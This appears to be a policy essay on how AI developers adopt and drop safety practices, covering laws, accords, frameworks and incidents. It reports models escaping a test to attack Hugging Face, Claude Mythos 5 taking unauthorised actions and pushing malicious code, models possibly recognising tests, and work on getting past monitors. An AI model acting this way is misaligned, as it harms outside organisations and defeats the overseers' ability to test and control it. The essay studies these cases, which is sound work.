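When California made frameworks compulsory, the oldest was two years old and nobody had shown that frameworks reduce harm. The law also weakens one test for a fad, which is whether companies drop the practice. If a large developer still has a framework in 2030, that will be little evidence that the company finds it useful, because dropping it would be illegal. And the law creates work for compliance staff, consultants and auditors, who will have their own reasons to defend the practice.

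SB 53 requires developers to publish a safety document and follow it, but leaves its contents fairly open. A developer can replace its thresholds or tests if it publishes the change and explains it, so companies can still abandon a method that turns out to be useless.

This freedom gives companies a reason to promise little, because the attorney general can act only on promises in the framework. The Midas Project has complained that Anthropic wrote a thinner framework for California than its voluntary one, which is the kind of result this incentive could produce. A law that punishes broken promises but sets few minimum standards may make frameworks both more honest and less ambitious.

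The best defence of SB 53 is that it was never meant to settle which practices work. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which a government may entrench bad rules if it acts early and may leave people exposed to serious harm if it waits. They propose letting companies design their own safeguards, making them disclose the evidence, and giving public bodies the means to check it. Later laws can then draw on what everyone has learned.

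That defence is persuasive for evidence of danger, but less so for evidence that frameworks help. SB 53 sets no common measure like the emissions reports that King and Lenox used to test Responsible Care. Each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so someone reading two reports may not be able to tell which model is more dangerous, let alone which framework did more good. The variety could be useful if some outcomes were comparable. California could require a few standard figures, such as how long a dangerous model was in internal use before anyone tested it, and let companies decide the rest.

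### A voluntary programme and an export ban

Governments can also press companies without passing a law. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. The White House began to consider reviewing such models before release. CSIS reports that in the same period Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal government's AI testing body, evaluate their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic had been doing this since 2024 and the other three had not followed, so alarm over Mythos and the prospect of new rules probably influenced them more than the two companies' example did.

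On 2 June, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary programme in which developers could give the government access to covered models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency would use secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models the programme covered. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing.

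Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) notes the programme's continuity with the voluntary testing commitments that companies made to the Biden White House in 2023. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a draft in May had allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials pushed for 14. This bargaining suggests that companies expected the programme to bind them more tightly than the 2023 commitments, since a company that felt free to decline would have had less reason to argue about the number of days.

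Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a specific company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The letter covered any transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to a foreign person anywhere (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). That included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's non-citizen employees. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for everyone (Fortune, 2026), presumably because it had no quick way to check each user's nationality. The department withdrew the directive on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive*).

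While Anthropic's models were still restricted, OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of generally, as it had planned. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default". In early July the administration approved a wider launch.

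Critics with very different politics concluded that the government had in effect created a licensing system. The liberal Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls the programme "a de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) calls it licensing in disguise. The critics have a strong case on OpenAI's release, because OpenAI changed its plan at the government's request two weeks after a rival lost its best products.

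The lesson for other developers is less clear. According to the Cato Institute, Anthropic had worked with officials on testing and believed it had satisfied them, and the government published no expert evaluation to justify the ban. The Defense Department had also been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. A rival could reasonably conclude that good relations with the administration mattered more than good tests. Abrahamson's forced selection works only if firms can tell which practice the government wants.

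The programme's terms don't help outsiders judge how much of the spread is the work of governments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that officials agreed the terms with the leading companies at the White House in early August but did not publish them. Smaller developers complained. Companies that weren't part of the talks can't copy rules they have never seen, though they could quickly copy a published safety framework.

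### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also known as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for NVIDIA (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch where the others agreed on the text, but neither company signed. No developer from outside the United States signed.

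The text contained no dates. In early December the six companies, with SpaceX replacing xAI, which it now owns, agreed on some deadlines with the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the deadlines, which are listed below beside the relevant commitments.

| Commitment in September | Deadline agreed in December |
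|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and keep models from hacking into systems | Announce a roadmap for technical controls by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks whether the controls work and problems get fixed | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
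| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Hire one by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board that oversees all this and receives the auditors' reports | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January 2027 |

The companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", sets no penalty for breaking it and no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The auditors will start before the companies are required to have minimum standards, so at first they may have little to audit against.

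The president signed the accord, but a competitor, Zuckerberg, drafted it. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he thought of the idea at a state dinner the week before. According to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026), he discussed principles with Huang and circulated a draft before the lunch, and Huang helped win support. Administration officials had some influence on the wording. The Seoul pledge probably had a similar origin, since CSIS thinks it reflected weeks of negotiation with the companies. In both cases the companies largely chose the practices, while governments provided the occasion and, at some point, the deadline.

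The design comes from standard corporate auditing, in which managers run controls, an internal team checks them, an outside firm audits them, and a board committee hears from everyone. A 2019 privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission required Meta, then called Facebook, to set up an independent board committee and accept an outside assessor. Zuckerberg may have reused that arrangement, though any large company's finance department could have suggested the same design.

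Whether or not the structure was borrowed, it addresses the weakness in governance that Stelling and colleagues had found in the safety frameworks. The promise to stop models from hacking into systems likewise addresses the summer's break-ins. The signatories were responding to evidence of danger, though no evidence yet shows that auditors of this kind would have prevented the attacks.

They also had a political reason to sign. Trump opposes new AI legislation, Congress is deadlocked, and Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls the accord a stopgap. A voluntary scheme that looks serious makes a law seem less urgent. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomes the accord as a path to self-regulation for a similar reason, but notes that it leaves other questions about governing frontier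 AI unresolved. The record of Responsible Care, which also had no penalties, gives reason to doubt that self-regulation will work.

### Standards bodies and antitrust law

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning their own standards body, in addition to the meetings they promised under the accord. Shared standards would make test results easier to compare, which SB 53 does not do. They would also change how practices spread, because companies would follow a common decision on which tests to adopt instead of watching what rivals did.

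American antitrust law limits how far competitors can coordinate on AI safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies can usually agree on how to measure a dangerous ability, since a common test leaves each free to decide what to build and when to sell it. An agreement to delay releases or train smaller models is much riskier legally, because it resembles a cartel's agreement to restrict output.

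Good intentions may not make such an agreement legal. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 1978, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous. An administration's support may not protect the agreement either. In 1940 the court held that oil companies were not immune from liability for fixing prices merely because officials had known about it and tacitly approved.

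Companies that write a standard can break antitrust law by using it against rivals, even if the standard is purely technical. In the 1980s makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep plastic conduit out of its code. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel conduit makers were not immune from an antitrust suit. The three companies planning the AI body are among the strongest developers, and a test that only a rich company could afford would hurt smaller ones. Open membership and published reasons for decisions would reduce that risk.

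Antitrust law may therefore encourage imitation. A developer that wants its rivals to be more careful cannot arrange with them to slow down without legal risk, but it can publish its own policy and hope that they copy it. Copying a competitor's published safeguard is normally legal if the companies have not agreed to do so. This legal difference may explain some of the resemblance between developers' policies.

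A new law would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same statute have not conspired. That may partly explain why OpenAI changed its position. It advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, fought SB 53 in 2025, and in 2026 asked California to extend the law to models still in training. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's own models gave the company an obvious reason for that last request, but it had already proposed a federal law in June, before the attack. The proposal called for tests for severe risks, comparable public reports and outside audits. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), these depend on groundwork that the proposal does not mention.

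OpenAI could gain from stronger rules. A law would bind competitors that might otherwise undercut it, and a federal law might replace differing state laws. These gains don't make the request insincere. A company that already pays for testing has good reason to want its rivals to pay for it too, and the public benefits if they do.

### Coerced, anticipatory or free?

An adoption is coerced if refusing would have brought a penalty or the loss of something the government controls. It is anticipatory if the company acted early because it expected a rule, or hoped to prevent or shape one. Otherwise it is free, although the company may still have been copying its peers. Many adoptions are mixed, and some could be classified only with the company's internal records.

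Anthropic's adoption of a framework in September 2023 comes closest to being voluntary, because neither the company's promises to the White House nor any bill yet required one. OpenAI's adoption in December 2023 is slightly harder to call voluntary. By then the Biden administration had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests, and European negotiators had just agreed on rules for general-purpose AI.

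The frameworks of early 2025 are better described as adopted in anticipation of regulation. The Seoul deadline carried no penalty, but the companies had made a public promise to governments that were considering laws on the same subject. Since January 2026 the law has required large developers to keep their frameworks, but these began as a choice or a precaution, so the twelve should not all be counted as the result of coercion.

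Early access for the government is the practice that moved furthest towards coercion. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to it in 2024, when they had little to fear from refusing. Three more companies joined in 2026 while the White House was considering its own review. After the export ban, a developer that refused an official request took a serious commercial risk, even though the executive order described participation as voluntary.

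The companies that signed the accord agreed to auditors mostly in anticipation of government action. Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign and have suffered no public penalty, so the pressure on the other companies cannot have been overwhelming. Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to admit outside assessors, so the accord might change the behaviour of Google, Meta, NVIDIA and SpaceX most.

If those four all hire auditors in the last weeks of December, the deadline will be the most likely reason for the timing. Microsoft and Amazon will then be a useful comparison, because they can see what the signatories do but have made no such promise. If they don't hire similar auditors during 2027, the signatures probably mattered. If they do so without a law requiring it, imitation will look more important, though demands from their customers could have the same effect.

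## Do developers change course when the evidence changes?

Several of the most expensive safety measures since 2025 came soon after a worrying test result or an accident, when no deadline was near. That is hard to explain if developers adopt safety practices mainly because their rivals have. A company trying only to match its rivals would have little reason to treat one of its models more strictly than another, or to stop work that those rivals were continuing. But companies can also cite evidence for decisions they would have made anyway, so it matters what the developer knew at the time and what it would probably have done without that knowledge.

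### Biological safeguards in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released two models on the same day with different safeguards. Claude Opus 4 had the stricter set, AI Safety Level 3, which Anthropic's framework requires for models that might help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. The less capable Claude Sonnet 4 stayed at Level 2.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes new filters that scan users' requests and the model's answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons-related material. Anthropic trained the filters on artificial examples of harmful and harmless conversations. It also introduced more than 100 security controls to protect the model's weights, including a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold them. Because the weights are so large, a thief would need a long time to copy them under that limit, which gives the company a chance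 to notice.

The evidence was weaker than the response suggests, because Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 needed Level 3 safeguards. Its framework also applied these stricter safeguards when the company could not show that a model was far enough below the threshold, and by May it could not show this for Opus 4. According to *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *TIME* reported that evaluators had found that the model might help novices build biological weapons.

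Anthropic would probably have introduced the safeguards eventually. It had decided that its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need them, but started preparing because it expected a later model to come closer to the threshold (Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The test results therefore mostly determined which model got the safeguards first. The best sign that the results mattered is that Anthropic left Sonnet 4 at Level 2. If it had wanted only the credit for being strict, it could have announced Level 3 for Sonnet 4 too.

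Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a stronger account in an October 2026 reply to a critic, quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He wrote that the company has strong biological safeguards because it had seen "concerning results in bio uplift trials", which compare how well people do with and without a model's help. It had also blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. Anthropic had reported those attempts only a few weeks earlier, so they better explain why it kept the safeguards than why it introduced them.

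Other developers took similar steps within months. In June 2025, as its models approached the "High" threshold for biology, OpenAI set out plans for stronger safeguards, more testing and tighter security, as it later recalled in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). In July it treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on the web, as its first model to reach that threshold, although it had no definitive proof. In August Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for the same kind of danger. Anthropic has since noted that some companies use filters much like its own.

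OpenAI had its own reasons to act, even though these dates make Anthropic look like the leader. OpenAI had published a warning about biological threats in February, and in April it had released o3 and o4-mini with a monitor that blocked dangerous requests about biology. Leading developers' models were improving at roughly the same pace, and the companies ran similar tests, so they were likely to get alarming results at about the same time, which explains the cluster better than copying does.

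Imitation may still have influenced how the companies acted when they were unsure what their models could do. Anthropic and OpenAI both applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, before they were sure their models required them. Once one company has done this publicly, another with equally unclear results would find it awkward to wait for proof.

The safeguards did not work as well as Anthropic thought. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report for security specialists, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that a gap in its filters had gone unnoticed for eleven months, and it raised its estimate of the past risk from known chemical and biological weapons. The safeguards had been in force for only about 15 months by then, although the gap may have affected only part of Claude's use.

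### Restricting models that can hack

The most alarming results in 2026 were in cybersecurity. By March, Anthropic had found that its model Mythos could hack about as well as a national intelligence agency, according to an update to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), a book that argues against building superhuman AI. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos to find and repair flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools.

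Amodei lists the delay of Mythos among the choices that cost Anthropic business. Mowshowitz agrees that such choices were expensive but thinks that, in several cases, other considerations left the company little choice. Mythos may be one of these cases, since Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new laws if criminals had used the model to break into hospitals or banks. But Anthropic had no such reason to hold the model back until a test showed that it could do this. Self-interest explains why the result changed the company's plans, but it does not make the result less important.

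OpenAI's decision about its model Astra is better documented. Its framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule this out for Astra.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the tests that followed. Astra scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. All were in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts,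 it also broke out of a protected browser and, separately, took full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

On 1 September, Astra became the first model OpenAI had rated Critical. OpenAI planned to release it widely but limit advanced hacking work to a small group of testers at first, and later to defenders in a programme called Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick the models into forbidden cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

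The two companies arrived at much the same arrangement. Anthropic also sells a general model, Fable 5, with cyber safeguards, and offers Mythos to approved users. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, since Glasswing came almost five months before OpenAI's announcement. But when a skill helps both attackers and defenders, a company has a reason of its own to sort customers into two groups. OpenAI had also begun tightening its cyber safeguards before Mythos was public, and had done so with each release since February, when it first rated a model High in cybersecurity.

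Government pressure is harder to rule out. A White House official said that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Two months earlier, the same administration had forced Anthropic to withdraw its best models, so OpenAI had good reason to inform it. Fear of the government could explain why OpenAI was open about Astra, but not why its own testers rated Astra higher than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had needed the administration's approval for a wide launch.

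### What OpenAI changed after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI paused some of its training in the summer of 2026, but only for particular kinds of work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: its models' attack on Hugging Face in July and the early results on Astra.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI had learned | What it did |
|---|---|---|
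| Late July | Its models had escaped from a test and attacked another company | Stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools to reach the internet, then let some resume under stricter controls |
| In the weeks after the breach | Its research systems needed stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release |
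| 7 August | Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity | Paused work on Astra that did not meet new security rules, and monitored all use of Astra with tools |
| 18 August | It needed more evidence that larger models would behave as intended | Announced that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was on hold |
| 28 August | The new safety and security requirements were in place | Restarted the large run |

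In OpenAI's new monitoring system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely breach of an important security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to stop the activity. The system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a company that only wanted to look careful would be unlikely to choose it.

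The effects of the two pieces of evidence can be roughly separated. OpenAI's framework already required stronger safeguards during the development of a Critical model, so the results on Astra would have slowed its work even if nobody had attacked Hugging Face. But the new monitoring also applies to training and tests of models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High. The breach explains this wider monitoring better than the Astra results do, because Sol had taken part in the breach and OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the test.

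OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" (Fortune, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Yet its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the monitors had been missing because the company underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Without the breach, OpenAI might still have extended its monitoring eventually, as its models became more capable, but it is very unlikely to have done so in a few weeks while holding up its own research.

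This is also an unusual case in which an accident gave a company evidence for a particular remedy. OpenAI had replayed the attack and found that its monitors would have raised the alarm in time. The AISI incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in nine of its 43 test runs, also pointed to a remedy. The agents could not have reached anyone outside without internet access, which AISI no longer gives them by default. Both remedies address a specific fault, so it is much easier to see whether they would have helped.

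OpenAI's written policy changed more slowly. In August, OpenAI announced that it would revise its Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from December 2023. In September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document why a large reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. The proposal is based on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that aviation and nuclear companies use, although OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet match their rigour. OpenAI described its safeguards further in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November, but had apparently not published a new framework by early December.

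OpenAI changed its engineers' daily work first and left the policy for later, the reverse of the usual decoupling. That is the better order if it has to choose, but the delay means outsiders can judge its conduct only against an old framework that OpenAI itself considers inadequate.

The *Financial Times* reported a move in the other direction in August, saying that OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding it and said the specialists in each risk all report to its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). According to both accounts, separate senior staff now handle biology and cybersecurity. The accounts differ mainly on whether a single team still exists.

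Anthropic had similar evidence that summer and reached a different decision. Its models had also broken into real organisations, but on 14 August it concluded that it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). It had also told Congress, in a letter it later walked back, that a faulty test set-up explained the break-ins better than misaligned goals did. If developers simply copied one another's safety measures, Anthropic should have felt some pressure to announce its own pause. But the contrast also shows that such evidence leaves companies room to disagree about whether to stop training, even when they take attacks by their own models seriously.

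### Thresholds that tests cannot settle

A safety framework works best if a test can show which side of a threshold a model is on. This proved harder than Anthropic had expected, and by February 2026 it had found biology in particular too ambiguous for its tests to settle which side a model was on. The same problem soon appeared with the threshold for how much AI speeds up AI research.

In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the speed of its research. Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was a speed-up of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's leading indicators.

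An estimated speed-up of 1.97 is only weak evidence that the true figure is below two. If the estimate has a standard error of 0.3, which would be quite precise for something this hard to measure, there is about a 46% chance that the true speed-up is above two. Anthropic would need an estimate of about 1.5 or less to be 95% confident that the speed-up was below two, and about 2.5 or more to be equally confident that it was above two. For estimates in between, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof.

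METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR saw a great deal of private data for its related assessment, but this did not remove the doubt. It found that much of the evidence Anthropic later redacted could be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

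METR had been more critical earlier in the year. Anthropic argued in its February report that the risk from models automating research was very low, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. By August, Anthropic's best tests of research tasks had stopped being useful because its models did too well on them.

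Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also lists changes to two thresholds since February, for automated AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. A company should redefine a threshold if it learns that the definition was bad, but it also has a reason to do so if it would prefer not to cross the threshold. The timing of these changes is awkward because the models were getting close to the thresholds. An outside reviewer could help by applying both the old and new definitions to the same model.

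A company can act on ambiguous test results when a safeguard takes few resources. In 2025 Anthropic treated doubt about Opus 4 as enough reason to adopt Level 3, whose filters needed only moderate extra computing power. It is much less confident about higher levels, and cites a report in which the research institute RAND judged that protecting model weights against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. As safeguards become more demanding, a company is likely to want stronger evidence before adopting them, but its tests are becoming less able to provide it.

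### When a model recognises the test

Another problem with behavioral tests is that a model may behave well because it is aware of being tested. METR (2026) warned in March that this could weaken the results Anthropic relied on for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic accepts the point, and its August risk report lists as a limitation that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

After the AISI incident, Anthropic and AISI both replayed the test with other models, and both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic credited better training, while AISI said the newer models might have recognised the test. Both explanations could be true, and counting attacks alone cannot separate their effects.

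The distinction greatly affects how much a clean result should reassure a developer. Suppose a new model has a 20% chance of being the kind that would attack outside systems, and that such a model attacks in half of the tests it treats as real. The new model then passes 20 tests without attacking. The table shows how worried the developer should still be.

| How well a dangerous model recognises tests | Chance that the model is dangerous after 20 clean tests | Effect of running more tests |
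|---|---|---|
| Never recognises them | Less than one in a million | Hardly needed |
| Recognises each one with a probability of 80% | 3% | The chance keeps falling |
| Has an even chance of recognising all of them | 11% | None |

In the last case, a developer could run a million tests and still face an 11% chance, because a dangerous model that recognises every test will pass them all. The developer can make progress only by changing the tests or observing the model during real work.

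OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking test that had led to the attack on Hugging Face, and placed tempting targets nearby that a model could attack instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, went for those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. This is OpenAI's most impressive result for Astra, and a striking improvement on the failure OpenAI most needed to fix. It is a sensible reason to trust Astra more than Sol, but how much more depends on whether Astra took the targets to be real.

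### METR's October review

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". In a review dated 20 October, METR's reviewers, Jurkovic and colleagues, agreed with "low" as a best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. Their reasoning bears on whether safety practices deserve credit for the lack of a catastrophe so far.

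It is less reassuring for a model to be safe because it cannot do much damage than because its safeguards work. A developer with no safeguards and an equally limited model would be about as safe. The reassurance also fades as models become more capable, whereas safeguards that worked might keep up. Anthropic's own argument begins with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do much harm unnoticed, but Anthropic concedes in its report that they might be better at this than it believes.

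The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if it existed. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so it is better evidence about the quality of Anthropic's argument than about its models. Still, the reviewers had no obvious reason to understate the value of safeguards that METR has spent years promoting.

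### Is there evidence that the practices reduce harm?

There is very little evidence on whether AI safety practices reduce harm. The main studies of safety frameworks and voluntary commitments, such as those by Stelling and Wang and their colleagues, score what companies have written or disclosed and do not measure harm. Nobody seems to have shown that developers with better frameworks or more thorough pre-release tests cause fewer incidents than other developers with similar models.

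The evidence for individual safeguards is better. OpenAI's figures show that Astra refuses more misuse attempts than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and its replay of the July attack suggests that monitors would have caught it. But these findings concern a training method and a piece of software, which a developer could use without having a framework, a capability threshold or a system card. OpenAI also chose and graded the tests itself, and the replay tested the monitors only on an attack that was already known.

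The best argument for frameworks is that they lead companies to adopt safeguards sooner. Anthropic's experience with Opus 4 supports this, because its framework specified what to do when test results were unclear. OpenAI's experience with Astra also supports it, because the company had promised years earlier to strengthen its safeguards at that point. But we cannot see what either company would have done without a framework. OpenAI made its fastest and widest change, monitoring models rated only High, after an accident that its framework had done nothing to prevent.

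Developers respond to evidence of danger much more readily than they look for evidence that their practices work, partly because evidence of danger often comes to light without anyone looking for it. When a model breaks into a company or passes a test that its predecessor failed, someone has to decide what to do. To learn whether a framework reduces harm, a developer would have to plan a comparison, wait for the results and publish them even if they were embarrassing. Few do, which is consistent with Meyer and Rowan's argument that organizations tend to avoid evaluating practices they adopt to appear legitimate.

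The imbalance also makes safeguards easier to add than to remove. Each alarming result is a reason to add one, but without evidence about which safeguards help, a company cannot tell which it could safely remove. Anthropic allowed for removal in 2025, when it said it might lift the Level 3 protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. A developer that showed a safeguard was useless, dropped it and published its reasons would give better proof that it follows the evidence than one that only adds safeguards.

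Rare disasters are a poor basis for comparing safeguards, but lesser failures are common enough to count. In its tests, Anthropic found about one break-in per 47,000 runs. If a new safeguard halved that rate, a researcher would need roughly 1.7 million runs before the change and the same number after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The researcher would need more runs if several break-ins shared a cause, as Anthropic's did. Anthropic's later search was far larger, covering hundreds of millions of transcripts.

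A quicker method is to create the failures deliberately. METR did this on a small scale in early 2026, when it tried to get past Anthropic's monitoring. Every few months, a developer could let outsiders plant a known number of dangerous actions among ordinary ones, then publish the share its monitors caught. If several companies ran the same exercise, the results would also show whether those with the most admired frameworks catch more.

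## Do developers drop safety commitments when their rivals do?

AI developers have weakened some of their safety promises, but they have not abandoned safety practices together, the way firms abandoned quality circles when that management fad ended. Several developers have also added competitor clauses to their safety frameworks, which tie their safeguards to what their rivals do. The most prominent retreat so far came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pause commitment before any rival had tested it. Under that commitment, Anthropic had promised to stop training or releasing models if its safeguards were not adequate.

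### The spread of competitor clauses

Anthropic's first framework, in September 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this with a much wider clause, which required only that a rival be close to passing a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards. Within six months, five more developers had some kind of clause about rivals, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research nonprofit in London.

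| Developer and date | How rivals' conduct matters | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | It may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether it follows its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones | Google removed this line in September 2025 |
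| Meta, February 2025 | A model is critical only if a disaster would not happen without that particular model | None specific to rivals |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | It considers how much a model helps beyond existing tools, including open-weight models | None specific to rivals |
| Amazon, February 2025 | It counts only help beyond public research and existing tools | None specific to rivals |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | It may adjust its safeguards if a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable ones | Confirm the facts, announce the change, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival |

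These clauses differ greatly in strength. Anthropic's and OpenAI's explicitly allow the companies to lower safeguards. Meta's works indirectly, through the definition of danger. If a rival has already released an equally capable model, Meta could argue that its own makes no new disaster possible, even though its model has not changed. Amazon's clause may not concern competitors, since the only existing tool it names is internet search.

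The dates provide little evidence about whether Meta, Microsoft and Amazon copied the idea, because all three were publishing their first frameworks for the Seoul deadline. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI are more informative because each began without a broad clause and added one when it revised its framework between October 2024 and April 2025. But they worded their clauses differently, and METR had suggested an exception of this kind when it introduced the idea of such policies in 2023. Growing competition also gave each company its own reason to want an exit. And a developer whose rivals have an exit has a reason other than fashion to add one, since otherwise it alone would have to keep its promises.

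These clauses can also become narrower. Google removed the broadest line from its clause after seven months, though it can still relax security for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker protection.

### When is it harmless to match a careless rival?

Anthropic justified its clause by arguing that, once a rival's poorly protected model exists, lowering Anthropic's own safeguards would add little risk. OpenAI similarly argued that such a rival would limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could help. These arguments are reasonable for some kinds of misuse. For example, filters on Claude will not stop a terrorist's attack if the terrorist can get the same help from another model.

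But a company can rely on this argument only if it knows that the rival's model has the dangerous ability and that its safeguards are weaker. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can establish either. Anthropic could not say for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold for biological weapons, and it knows much less about other companies' models. Developers also keep some safeguards secret, so a rival may look less careful than it is.

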